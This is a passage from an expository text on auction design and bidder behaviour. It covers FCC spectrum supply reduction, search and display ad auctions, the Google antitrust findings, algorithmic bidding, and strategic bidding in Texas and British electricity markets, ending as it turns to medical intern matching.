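*Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov, 2019) gives the clearest case of supply reduction. OTA Broadcasting had bought 11 stations in the Pittsburgh market for $8.6 million. It sold five of them to the FCC for $73.9 million and withdrew the other six at prices that totalled almost $273 million. An honest bidder who withdrew at those prices would have valued the six at about that much. Later in 2017, OTA resold five of the six for $275,000 in total and apparently let the sixth licence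 lapse.

Researchers rarely have such good evidence of what an item was worth to a bidder. OTA may have sold cheaply and in a hurry for tax reasons, but Aperjis and colleagues calculate that this could hardly justify a value above one or two million dollars.

Other owners seem to have done the same. Of the 24 UHF stations that left in the first round, 17 interfered with another station that the same owner had entered. Only 39 per cent of all UHF stations in the auction did so. Central Michigan University, which is not a speculator, entered five stations and tried to withdraw four of them in the first round.

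### How much did withholding cost?

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole auction. They used data on advertising, cash flow and past sales to estimate what 1,670 stations were worth as businesses, and drew 100 sets of possible values to allow for uncertainty. For each set, they simulated the auction with honest bidding on every station. They then let owners of several stations in the same local market choose whether to bid honestly on each one or withhold it from the start. They searched for every equilibrium in each market and averaged the resulting payments.

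| Spectrum to clear | Payments if all bid honestly | Payments with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

Only the lower percentage applies to the amount of spectrum the FCC finally bought. At that target, withholding about 29 stations was enough to produce the increase. Owners with one station in a market gained almost as much in percentage terms as those with several.

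The simulation assumes that every eligible station takes part, that owners know what all the stations are worth and that they don't coordinate their bids across markets. It also predicts far lower payments than the $10.1 billion the FCC paid. When Doraszelski and colleagues included only the stations that took part, the prediction rose to $4.8 billion, but the increase from withholding fell to 9.8 per cent.

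They consider their main estimates conservative, partly because owners could also withhold a station in one market to raise prices in a neighbouring one. When they let one firm do this near Philadelphia in the model, payments there rose by another 6.3 per cent. The 9.8 per cent figure may also be too low because it rests on the assumption that stations that never entered would have stayed out even under honest bidding, and some owners may have kept stations out to raise prices. The case that withholding raised payments is strong, but the model accounts for less than half of the real total, so it can't reliably show by how many dollars.

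Withholding probably did not stop the FCC from clearing more spectrum. Buying enough stations to clear 108 MHz would have cost $40.3 billion, about twice the $19.7 billion that carriers offered. Even if withholding had inflated that cost by 42.4 per cent, honest bidding would have reduced it only to about $28 billion, still well above the carriers' offer.

The study also roughly indicates whether owners of single stations bid honestly. For 99 stations that it valued by their cash flow, and whose owners had no other station in the country, the price at which the owner left the auction rose by about $1.14 for each extra dollar of estimated value. That is statistically indistinguishable from the one dollar that honest bidding predicts. For 52 stations valued only for their licences and reach, the figure was more than $8, but the data on those stations are poor, so the estimates may be wrong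 rather than the theory.

### Possible remedies

Doraszelski and colleagues suggest requiring an owner who withholds a station to withhold all of its stations with higher opening prices too. Owners could then no longer withhold a lower-priced station to sell a higher-priced one for more. In the simulations, the rule removed 71 per cent of the increase in payments at the 84 MHz target and 89 per cent at 126 MHz. They leave open whether such a rule would be legal.

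The FCC could also have allowed more than 0.5 per cent interference. Stations would then have been easier to fit together, so withholding one would have had less effect on the others' prices. In simulations of the Philadelphia market, limits of 2 and 10 per cent reduced both total payments and the gains from withholding, but some viewers would have had worse reception.

Aperjis and colleagues prefer a version of VCG pricing that treats an owner of several stations as one bidder. In their simplified models, this makes honest bidding a dominant strategy again, because withholding one station cannot raise what the owner receives for another. But the FCC would have to solve the same optimisation problems that led it to reject VCG pricing.

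## What happened when advertising space was sold by continuous auction?

Governments hold spectrum auctions every few years at most, so bidders get little practice. Search engines auction advertising space whenever someone types in a query, and advertisers can change their bids at any time. If experience teaches people to play an equilibrium, these advertisers should learn to play one. The sellers can also learn, because a private company can change its auction rules without asking a legislature.

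In the early years of the web, sites mostly sold advertising through negotiated contracts for a fixed number of showings. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began auctioning positions next to search results. Advertisers bid on a keyword such as "Hawaii", and their ads appeared in order of their bids. Each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad.

### Bidding cycles at Overture

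Suppose a click is worth 80 cents to Ada and 60 cents to Ben. If Ben bids 60 cents, Ada bids 61 and takes the top position. Ben can get the second position for the minimum bid of 5 cents, so he drops to 5. Ada then drops to 6. Ben bids 7 to take the top position, and the two outbid each other by a cent at a time until Ada reaches 61 cents and Ben drops back to 5. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, because one bidder always wants to change.

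Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found this sawtooth pattern in bids on 1,000 of Overture's top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. The cycles appeared for most keywords most of the time, and software made them faster. Overture offered a program that raised an advertiser's bid a cent at a time, up to a set maximum, and lowered it when the advertiser could keep its position for less.

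Cycling is inefficient because the advertiser who values the top position most holds it only about half the time. To estimate what it cost Overture, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared actual revenue with what Overture would have earned under VCG pricing, using each advertiser's highest bid in a week as an estimate of its value. VCG pricing would have earned about 7 per cent more on average on keywords with at least ten bidders, but about a third less across all keywords. Both estimates of VCG revenue are probably too low, since advertisers may never have bid their full values. Edelman and Ostrovsky emphasise the popular keywords because competition was growing, but their figures don't show that Overture was losing revenue on a typical keyword.

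The cycles may also be rational. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* models advertisers who respond to each other over time, and finds that cycling can be an equilibrium under both first-price and second-price rules. Bidding records from two search engines fit this pattern. The cycles therefore contradict models in which everyone bids once, but not necessarily equilibrium theory as a whole.

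### The generalised second-price auction

In February 2002, Google made much of this adjustment unnecessary by automatically charging each advertiser only what it needed to pay to stay above the next one down. In the simplest version of this generalised second-price auction, ads appear in order of their bids, and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. Overture later adopted the format too. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that such auctions brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

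Google referred to Vickrey and Nobel Prize-winning theory in its advertising material, but its auction is the same as Vickrey's only when there is one position to sell. With more than one, bidding one's value is not a dominant strategy.

Suppose the first position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. A click is worth $10 to Ada, $4 to Ben and $2 to Cora. If all three bid their values, Ada comes first, pays Ben's bid of $4 per click and gains (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If she bids $3 instead, she comes second and loses one click an hour, but she pays only Cora's bid of $2 per click and gains (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592 an hour.

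VCG pricing would remove this temptation. When Ada takes the first position, Ben loses one click worth $4 and Cora loses 199 clicks worth $2 each. Ada would therefore pay $402 an hour, or $2.01 a click, and gain $1,598.

Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons why the search engines didn't switch to VCG pricing. VCG is hard to explain to advertisers, and it brings in less money for the same bids. A search engine that switched would lose revenue until advertisers learned to bid higher, and it could not be sure how quickly they would.

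### Where should the bids settle?

Edelman and colleagues looked for bids that advertisers would have no reason to change once they had learned each other's values. Hal Varian, an economist who worked for Google, independently found the same equilibria.

In another example with the same three advertisers, the second position gets only 100 clicks an hour. Ben holds it, pays Cora's bid of $2 and gains $200 an hour. He can raise his own bid without paying more, and this raises Ada's price. But Ada could then lower her bid to just below his, leaving him in first place and paying almost as much as he bid. At a bid of $3, he would still gain (4 − 3) × 200 = $200 an hour, but at any higher bid he would be worse off than before.

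Ben can therefore safely raise his bid to $3. Ada then pays $600 an hour and Ben pays $200, as they would under VCG pricing. Edelman and colleagues call an equilibrium locally envy-free if no advertiser would gain by swapping bids with the one directly above. They prove that one such equilibrium always has the same payments as VCG pricing, and that no other locally envy-free equilibrium earns the search engine less.

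Other equilibria can earn the seller more. If Ben bids his full value of $4, the result is also a locally envy-free equilibrium, and Ada pays $800 an hour. Predicted total revenue therefore ranges from $800 to $1,000 an hour, even if nobody bids above their value.

To narrow the range, Edelman and colleagues study an imaginary version of the auction in which a clock shows a rising price and each advertiser's bid is the price at which it quits. Cora quits at $2 and Ben at $3, which again gives the VCG payments. This is the only equilibrium in which bids vary smoothly with values, and advertisers don't need to know each other's values to play it. Real keyword auctions have no clock, so the model is a suggestion about how bids might converge.

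Varian reported in 2006 that this kind of equilibrium described Google's prices reasonably well. His test was fairly lenient, because he had to infer what clicks were worth to advertisers from the same bids. Edelman and Ostrovsky found much less stability when they recorded the rankings for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes in the spring of 2005. On each site, a different ad took the top position after a median of 14 minutes. Two websites kept replacing each other at the top of Yahoo's results for "mesothelioma", while Travelocity stayed first for "car rent" throughout.

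The value of a click is unlikely to change every quarter of an hour. But Edelman and Ostrovsky could not see the bids, and some of the changes may have had technical causes. The two findings are also compatible, since average prices can be close to an equilibrium while individual bids keep changing.

### Yahoo's experiment with reserve prices

Under Myerson's theory of the optimal auction, sellers should set reserve prices, and Yahoo was able to test this advice. Edelman and Schwarz show in *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment* that a search engine's best reserve price does not depend on how many advertisers bid.

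A single-item auction shows why. A reserve price changes what the winner pays only if every other bid is below it, and the seller is then in effect making one buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best offer is 50, regardless of the number of bidders. But the reserve adds less revenue when there are more bidders. With two, it raises average revenue from 33.3 to 41.7, as in the earlier example. With ten, average revenue is already 81.8 without a reserve, and adding one raises it by less than 0.01.

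In a search auction, a reserve price can also raise the prices of higher positions. If the search engine in the example sets a reserve of $3, Cora drops out and Ben pays $3 instead of $2. He now gains $100 an hour. He would gain the same from the first position at a price of $3.50, so he can safely raise his bid to that amount. Ada's price then rises from $3 to $3.50, even though she is well above the reserve. Total revenue rises from $800 to $1,000.

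Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) tested the advice in a large field experiment at Yahoo, reported in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*. They set new reserve prices based on the theory for a randomly selected treatment group and left the control group at the old level of 10 cents, according to *Reserve prices in ad auctions* (2010). Revenue increased substantially, as the theory predicted.

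Because the groups were assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the spectrum auctions can provide. But it supports the advice to sellers more than the account of how advertisers bid, because a higher reserve price can raise revenue even if advertisers don't change their bids. A better test of the theory would compare its recommended reserve prices with somewhat higher and lower ones.

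*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a later experiment at a major publisher, where reserve prices raised revenue by 35 per cent compared with having none. It also reports that advertisers seemed to need a minimum number of showings to reach enough people. Such advertisers do not treat each ad as a separate purchase, contrary to the standard theory.

### Why display advertising moved to first-price auctions

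Display ads are the banners and pictures on news sites and other web pages. Publishers usually sell the space for them through ad exchanges, which hold an auction just before the page loads. The exchanges originally used second-price rules, but by 2019 most of the market, including Google's exchange, had switched to first-price auctions. Google kept second-price rules for search ads.

Exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions mainly because publishers had begun offering the same space on several exchanges at once. Suppose Ada bids 10 on one exchange, where the next bid is 4, while Ben bids 7 on another, where the next bid is 6. Under second-price rules, the first exchange offers the publisher 4 and the second offers 6. The publisher takes the 6, and Ada loses to Ben even though she bid more. She could not have won by bidding higher, because her exchange's offer depended on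 the runner-up. Under first-price rules, each exchange would pass on its winning bid, and the publisher could compare 10 with 7.

Under the new rules, advertisers who kept bidding their full values would gain nothing from winning. Shumpei Goke, Gabriel Weintraub and colleagues studied publishers that switched at different times. Revenue per ad sold jumped by 35 to 75 per cent relative to publishers that had not switched, which suggests that many advertisers did not lower their bids enough at first. After the later switches, the increase faded, which is consistent with advertisers learning to bid below their values. The revenue equivalence theorem predicted the long-run result better than the immediate one.

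### Can bidders trust the auctioneer?

First-price auctions also help bidders who don't trust the seller. An auction is credible if the seller can't profit by cheating unnoticed. Akbarpour and Li showed that, among revenue-maximising auctions of a single item that finish in one round of sealed bids, only the first-price auction is credible. The winner pays what she bid, so the seller can't inflate her price.

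If the seller wants the auction to be strategy-proof as well, it has to use rising open bids. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and Ben has just quit at 70. The seller could invent a bidder who keeps going to 80. But the seller knows only that Ada's value is between 70 and 100, so there is a one-in-three chance that she will quit first and the item will go unsold. The fake bid would bring in an average of 80 × 2/3, or about 53, less than the 70 Ada would pay now. A seller who had already seen Ada's sealed bid would not face this risk.

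Real search auctions give the seller even more discretion. Google multiplies each bid by a quality score, which partly reflects how likely people are to click on the ad. It ranks ads by the result and charges each advertiser just enough to stay ahead of the next. Suppose Ada bids $10 with a score of 1, and Ben bids $4 with a score of 0.5. Ada's total is 10 and Ben's is 2, so she pays $2. If Google raises Ben's score to 0.55, Ada pays $2.20. Her price has risen by 10 per cent with no change in bids or positions, and she cannot tell whether Ben bid more or Google changed the formula.

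### What the courts found about Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. Trial slides in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote his finding that Google had profitably raised the prices of text ads well above a competitive level. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, the court found that Google used "pricing knobs" to raise prices by 5 to 15 per cent at a time. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed the higher costs but didn't realise Google was responsible. One method was "squashing", which The Current describes as raising the runner-up's bid so that the winner paid more.

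This is close to the problem Akbarpour and Li describe, although their model assumes that the seller has promised to follow fixed rules, and Google had never published a formula that advertisers could use to check their prices. The finding also makes the evidence on bidding harder to interpret, because what researchers study as advertisers' responses to each other may partly be responses to changes in the rules.

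The search judgment requires Google to report regularly to the plaintiffs and a technical committee on changes to its text-ad auction. For each change covered, Google must either show that it has told the public or explain why it doesn't need to. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that this duty was not yet in operation in early May. The plaintiffs still had to propose the terms of the reports, and the agreement giving the committee access to Google's code had not been signed.

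A second case concerned display ads. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that publishers use to manage their ad space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the policies that strengthened Google's position. "First Look" let Google's exchange buy an ad space before other exchanges could compete for it in real time. "Last Look" let it see the best rival offer before making its own. If a rival exchange offered 6, Google's could win at 6.01 on behalf of an advertiser willing to pay 10, while its rivals had to guess how much to bid.

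Google gave up Last Look when it moved to first-price auctions, but introduced "Unified Pricing Rules" at the same time. These stopped publishers from setting a higher reserve price for Google's exchange than for others. Optimal auction theory suggests that a seller may want to set a higher reserve price for one group of buyers if that group tends to be willing to pay more.

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to make Google sell its exchange or its publisher software. She instead imposed rules of conduct for six years, though the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must make its products work with rival systems, and it agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to stop its buying tool for advertisers from bidding in a discriminatory way. Rijo (2026) reports a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. Later in September, the department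 had not ruled out appealing the decision not to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### Software with a budget or a target

Software now places most advertising bids. An advertiser typically sets a budget or a target return, and the software decides how much to bid in each of thousands of auctions. The argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction fails here because it treats each auction separately.

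Suppose Ada has a budget of 10 and will see two ad spaces, one after the other, each worth 10 to her. The highest rival bid is 8 for the first and 3 for the second. If she bids 10 each time, she wins the first for 8, can't afford the second and gains 2. If she bids 5 each time, she loses the first, wins the second for 3 and gains 7. Because her budget is limited, she does better by bidding below her value.

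A target return can have the opposite effect. Suppose Ben tells his software to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. Two ad spaces are worth 10 each to him, and the highest rival bids are 4 and 15. Bidding his true value of 10 for each wins only the first. Bidding 16 for each wins both for a total of 19, which is within their combined value of 20, because the gain of 6 on the first space covers the loss of 5 on the second. The software has followed Ben's instructions, but his profit falls from 6 to 1.

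In both cases, the software can multiply every value by the same factor, below 1 for Ada and above 1 for Ben. The right factor depends on rivals' bids, so the bidder again has to predict them, which second-price rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

Advertisers seem to have bid to maximise their return on investment for a long time. Auerbach, Galenson and Sundararajan studied data from Yahoo's first-price search auctions and found that a large share of advertisers may have been doing this across keywords. Their test can rule out this strategy but can't prove that an advertiser used it.

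### Programs that learn to bid

Other software learns from experience. In Q-learning, a program estimates how much each possible bid will earn in the long run. It usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated repeated auctions between such programs. The programs settled on bids well below their values in first-price auctions, as if they were colluding, but not in second-price auctions.

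Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute this to how much a program should raise its bid to win. To beat a low bid in a first-price auction, a program should exceed it by only one increment. After a period of experimentation, the programs can therefore return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, bidding much higher costs the winner nothing extra, so low bids are harder to sustain. First-price auctions became more competitive when the programs were also given the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched its exchange to first-price rules.

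Later simulations suggest that whether the programs appear to collude depends heavily on software settings, such as their starting estimates. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment with two programs that each valued the item at 1. In equilibrium, both would bid 0.90 or 0.95 in a first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz had set the starting estimates as high as if every bid would win the item for free in every round.

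*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that first-price and second-price auctions earned almost the same revenue when the bidding programs used simple Q-learning and values were constant. Second-price auctions earned more when the programs also took account of information about the current auction, while first-price auctions earned more when the programs spread a budget over many auctions. The budget result may be the most relevant to sellers, since budgets are common in real advertising, but all of these results come from simulations, and the programs that companies actually use are mostly secret.

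## Do experienced traders play the equilibrium?

Advertisers get far more practice than bidders for spectrum, but researchers seldom know what a click is worth to an advertiser, so it is hard to tell whether practice has taught advertisers to bid well. Many auction studies assume that bidders play an equilibrium and infer their values from their bids. Suppose Ada bids 40 for a painting in a first-price auction against one rival, where the equilibrium is to bid half one's value. A researcher who assumes equilibrium concludes that the painting is worth 80 to her. If she actually bids two thirds of her value, it is worth only 60. Her bid is 40 in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from it which assumption is right, which economists call an identification problem.

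Wholesale electricity is a rare exception because outsiders can estimate what a power station costs to run. Fuel is the main expense, and fuel prices and the efficiency of each generating unit are public. Researchers can work out a company's most profitable bid and compare it with the one the company made.

### How far above cost should a company bid?

Supply and demand for electricity have to match at every moment. When Texas opened its wholesale market in 2001, companies sold most of their power through private contracts and told the grid operator, ERCOT, a day ahead how much they planned to generate. ERCOT then ran a balancing auction to correct for hot weather, breakdowns and other surprises. The auction handled 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power.

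For each hour, a company submitted a schedule showing how much it would raise or cut its output at every price. ERCOT chose the price at which the schedules together met demand, and everyone traded at that price, which makes this a uniform-price auction. A seller can gain by holding back some of its output to raise the price of the rest, as the owners of several television stations can by holding back some of their stations.

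Suppose Ada's company can generate power for $20 per megawatt-hour. Its rivals offer more as the price rises, which leaves less for Ada. At a price of p dollars she can sell 500 − 10p megawatts, which economists call her residual demand. Her profit per hour is

(p − 20) × (500 − 10p).

This is zero at prices of 20 and 50 and peaks midway, at 35. She then sells 150 megawatts and earns $2,250.

At that price, Ada has nothing to gain from a small change. Charging a dollar more would earn her another dollar on each of 150 megawatts, but she would lose sales of 10 megawatts that bring her $15 each. In general, the best price satisfies

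price − marginal cost = (output − contracted output) / (sales lost per dollar of price increase).

Marginal cost is the cost of generating one more megawatt-hour. Ada has already sold her contracted output at a fixed price, so a higher auction price earns her nothing on it. If she has contracts for 100 megawatts, her best price falls to $30 and she generates 200 megawatts. If she has contracts for 400, her best price is $15, which is below her cost. She then generates 350 megawatts and buys the other 50 in the auction, so she wants the price to be low.

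Ada has to bid before she knows how hot the evening will be. But if the weather changes demand by the same amount at every price, each dollar increase in price still loses her 10 megawatts of sales. So she can offer her contracted output plus 10 megawatts for every dollar by which the price exceeds $20. This schedule gives her the best result at any level of demand. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) shows that schedules of this kind can form an equilibrium if companies' private information about their contracts shifts their schedules without changing the slope.

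Wolfram (1998) found in *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* that electricity companies in England and Wales raised their bids strategically, as theory predicts for sellers of many units. It is harder to determine whether companies raise their bids by the right amount.

### How Texas companies bid

Hortaçsu and Puller studied weekday auctions at 6 p.m. from September 2001 to January 2003. They calculated the best schedule for each company and measured how much of the available gain the company earned. A company would score zero if it did not bid and 100 per cent if it used the best schedule.

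| Company | Available gain ($ per hour) | Actual gain ($ per hour) | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | 2,407 | 185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 820 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 221 | 45% |

Of the 35 companies, 22 earned less than 20 per cent of the profit they could have made by bidding optimally. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that companies with large stakes bid close to the theoretical optimum, but their evidence comes mainly from Reliant. TXU owned more generating capacity than Reliant and earned half as large a share of its potential profit.

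Most companies submitted schedules that were too steep, meaning that they offered to change their output too little as the price changed. One evening in May 2002, for example, Guadalupe had a unit that could generate for $28. It offered to produce more only if the price reached $33 and to cut back only if the price fell to $11, so in practice the company was staying out of the auction.

Little of the shortfall arises because companies can't see their rivals' bids in advance. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule of assuming that rivals would bid as they had three days earlier. Companies could work out those earlier bids from figures that ERCOT published. Following the rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best schedule. Even Reliant would have gained about a quarter more by following it.

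Steep bids also kept cheaper plants idle while more expensive ones ran. Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that balancing power cost 27 per cent more to produce than it needed to. They class six companies as strategic, and attribute 81 per cent of the excess to the other companies and the rest to the six using their market power. These figures cover only 62 of the 220 evenings, mostly from the market's first six months. The split is also rough, because the six include TXU and Calpine, whose bids were far from optimal, and some of the other companies' markups would have been justified.

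### How many steps ahead do companies think?

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) tried to explain these bids with a model from laboratory research called a cognitive hierarchy. A level-0 player does not think about rivals. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player assumes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 makes the best reply to the rivals they expect, but they underestimate those rivals. In equilibrium, players' beliefs about one another are correct.

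In the Texas version, a level-0 company offers only its contracted output, whatever the price. Suppose Ada has no contracts and believes that most of her rivals bid like this. She would actually lose 10 megawatts of sales for each dollar the price rises, but she expects to lose only 2. She therefore makes her schedule too steep, offering 2 megawatts for each dollar above her cost. The price settles at $45, and she sells 50 megawatts and earns $1,250 instead of the $2,250 she could have earned.

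Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted the model to 12 companies in 99 auctions from the market's second year. Larger companies reasoned further ahead. The smallest of the 12, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being level 1.

Staff also seem to have mattered, since companies whose traders had degrees in economics, finance or business tended to rank higher. In slides about the study, Hortaçsu and colleagues compare two traders. The one at the larger company had spent five years in energy trading, while the one at the smaller company, a municipal utility with two generating units, had spent two years on a trading desk and more than twenty in system operations. But the researchers had to identify many of the traders from LinkedIn and similar sources, so this evidence is less reliable than the data on bids and costs.

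The model explained 67 per cent of the variation in companies' profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every company made the best reply to its rivals' actual bids. Part of this advantage comes from the researchers' definition of level 0, which resembled the bids of the least successful companies. Pakes (2017), who discussed an early version of *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* at a conference, noted that the model relied on detailed, untested assumptions, though he accepted that research had to start somewhere.

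A nuclear outage in October and November 2002 provided a better test. It removed about 2,300 megawatts of supply, and the plants that could replace it were increasingly expensive. Companies would therefore lose fewer sales by raising their prices, so they should have bid more steeply. The three largest did so, while the three smallest reacted only to changes in their own costs. But the smallest had been offering only about 1 extra megawatt for each dollar increase in price, compared with 73 for the largest, so they had little room to react.

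Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the model without the outage months and used it to predict profits in those months. The model explained 56 per cent of the variation, compared with 25 per cent for the best-reply model. This test is more persuasive than the fit to the original data.

They then simulated the value of better reasoning. They also simulated mergers of companies' bidding operations, assuming the larger company's traders would take over.

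| Change | Production cost when demand exceeds plans | Production cost when demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies reason like the median one | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Companies above the median reason like the largest | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest companies merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest companies merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest companies merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

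Here, a merger with a very small company lowers costs because that company's cheap plants finally run, although competition authorities usually worry that mergers will raise prices. The loss of competition matters more when the smaller partner already bids fairly well. The percentages apply only to the balancing auction, so the savings would be a small part of the state's total generating costs.

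### Were the small companies really making mistakes?

One objection is that the researchers had to infer companies' contracts, which affect the best bid, from the bids themselves. By the pricing formula, a company generating exactly its contracted output should bid its marginal cost, so they took the contracted amount to be the output at which its schedule crosses its cost curve. A company that bids badly might cross the curve in the wrong place. But in Ada's example, contracts only shift the best schedule sideways. She should offer 10 more megawatts for each dollar the price rises, whether she has contracts for 100 megawatts or 400. Errors about contracts could therefore distort the profit figures, but they do not explain why so many schedules were too steep.

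Starting up a power station is expensive, which could also make a company reluctant to change its output. The researchers avoided this by counting only units that were already running. Most of the units that adjusted their output were gas-fired and could change it quickly. Large companies' units were, if anything, slightly slower to adjust than small companies'. Collusion is also unlikely, since the small companies that sold almost nothing would have needed secret payments from the large ones.

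Small stakes are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Someone in the industry told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Denton, a small municipal utility, could have gained only $31 an hour, or less than $300,000 a year even if every hour were as profitable as 6 p.m. Denton was probably right not to set up a trading operation.

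This does not explain Guadalupe, which missed out on about $2,240 an hour, or nearly $20 million a year by the same calculation. Other hours may have been less profitable, but they would have to be nearly worthless for a trading desk to cost more than it earned. In a similar calculation, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated that the companies in their study could gain between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year by bidding well rather than staying out.

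Some companies may not have known how much they were losing. Several told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done, and that they found the study useful for this reason.

### A new market in Britain

In Britain, National Grid has to keep the frequency of the electricity supply close to 50 cycles per second. It pays some power stations to stand ready to adjust their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, stations had to provide it at a fixed price of around £1.70 per megawatt-hour. After that, companies could set a price for each generating unit once a month, and National Grid paid them what they asked. It sometimes chose more expensive units because they could respond more precisely or were better placed to adjust.

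Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed this market for its first six years. Demand and the number of active stations were fairly stable until mid-2009, so they attribute earlier changes in bids mainly to learning.

At first, companies tried very different prices. Ian Foy, the head of energy management at Drax, called the early bidding partly "guess work". Drax, which became the largest seller, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and within a year its revenue from the market more than tripled. The average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20 by February 2007, partly because of large increases at Drax. Two rivals, Seabank and Barking, then cut their prices sharply and took business from Drax, which had to cut its prices too. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its price for two months, apparently to see whether others would follow. Nobody did, and it lowered the price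 again.

By May 2009 the average had fallen to £4.80, and it stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 for the rest of the study. The average took three and a half to four years of monthly bidding to settle.

Doraszelski and colleagues compared several models of how companies learn. In fictitious play, a company expects its rivals to behave as they have in the past. Suppose a rival charged £7, £6 and £5 in the last three months. A company that gives each month equal weight expects £6. If it gives each month half as much weight as the one after it, it expects about £5.57. A company that looks only at the latest month expects £5. The researchers combined fictitious play with a model in which companies gradually estimate how strongly National Grid reacts to price.

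None of these models could easily explain the early experiments. While prices were falling, the most accurate models gave most weight to rivals' recent bids. They missed the average monthly price by about 28 pence, compared with 53 pence for an equilibrium model in which companies already understood demand. After prices settled, the errors were about 15 and 17 pence, respectively.

The equilibrium model fits the last period well partly because of how costs were estimated. The researchers had no separate cost data, so they inferred costs from the late bids by assuming that companies no longer made systematic mistakes, which is a milder version of the identification problem. The resulting average cost of £1.40 is at least plausible, since the old fixed price was meant to reflect costs. Bids also stayed close to the predicted equilibrium when National Grid nearly doubled its use of a competing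 kind of contract in 2010.

The companies may have learned slowly partly because their mistakes cost them little. Most of the ten largest set prices that were on average 14 to 24 per cent away from the best ones in hindsight, but this cost them only between 0.5 and 8.2 per cent of their profits. A company whose profit hardly changes when it adjusts its price has little reason to keep adjusting and learns little when it does. The mistakes hardly affected efficiency, because the stations had similar costs, and mostly changed how much National Grid paid.

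### Practice, scale and feedback

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to bring traders to equilibrium. Texas companies bid in 8,760 hourly auctions in the market's first year, while the British companies needed fewer than 50 monthly rounds to settle. Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that the average Texas company's share of the available gain rose by about 10 percentage points a year, but the later study found almost no learning in the second year, when companies offered no more capacity than in the first.

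The British companies had an easier task in some ways. They chose one price per unit each month, while a Texas schedule could have up to 40 steps. National Grid regularly published every unit's bid and sales, whereas companies in Texas quickly received figures for the whole market but waited six months to see individual rivals' bids. Frequency response was also lucrative enough to attract attention, since even the tenth-largest seller earned about £200,000 a month.

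Size is a less consistent explanation. In Texas, companies with more at stake generally bid better, although Guadalupe and Central Power and Light were large exceptions. In Britain, larger companies were hardly more likely than smaller ones to move their bids in the right direction. It may be enough for a company to employ someone to study the market, and large companies can more easily afford to do so.

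Equilibrium looks most useful for predicting established markets, where attentive bidders face simple choices and can see what their rivals did. It is less useful for the first few years after a reform, which governments often most want to predict. The learning period can also have lasting effects. NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium* points out that a market may have several equilibria, and that companies' early choices can affect which one it reaches.

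## How do matching systems for doctors and schools work, and which ones last?

Hospitals usually fix new doctors' salaries in advance and then choose among applicants on other grounds. State schools are free, so in both cases the jobs or school places have to be allocated by something other than price.

### Job offers two years early

American hospitals began hiring new medical graduates as interns around 1900. There were more posts than graduates, so hospitals competed, partly by making offers a little earlier than their rivals. Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, describes what followed. In 1926 the Presbyterian Hospital in New York decided to wait until April of the students' final year, hoping others would do the same, but soon gave up. By 1939 hospitals were filling most posts by the Christmas of the final year. By 1944 they were filling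 them two full years before the job began, without knowing students' final grades.

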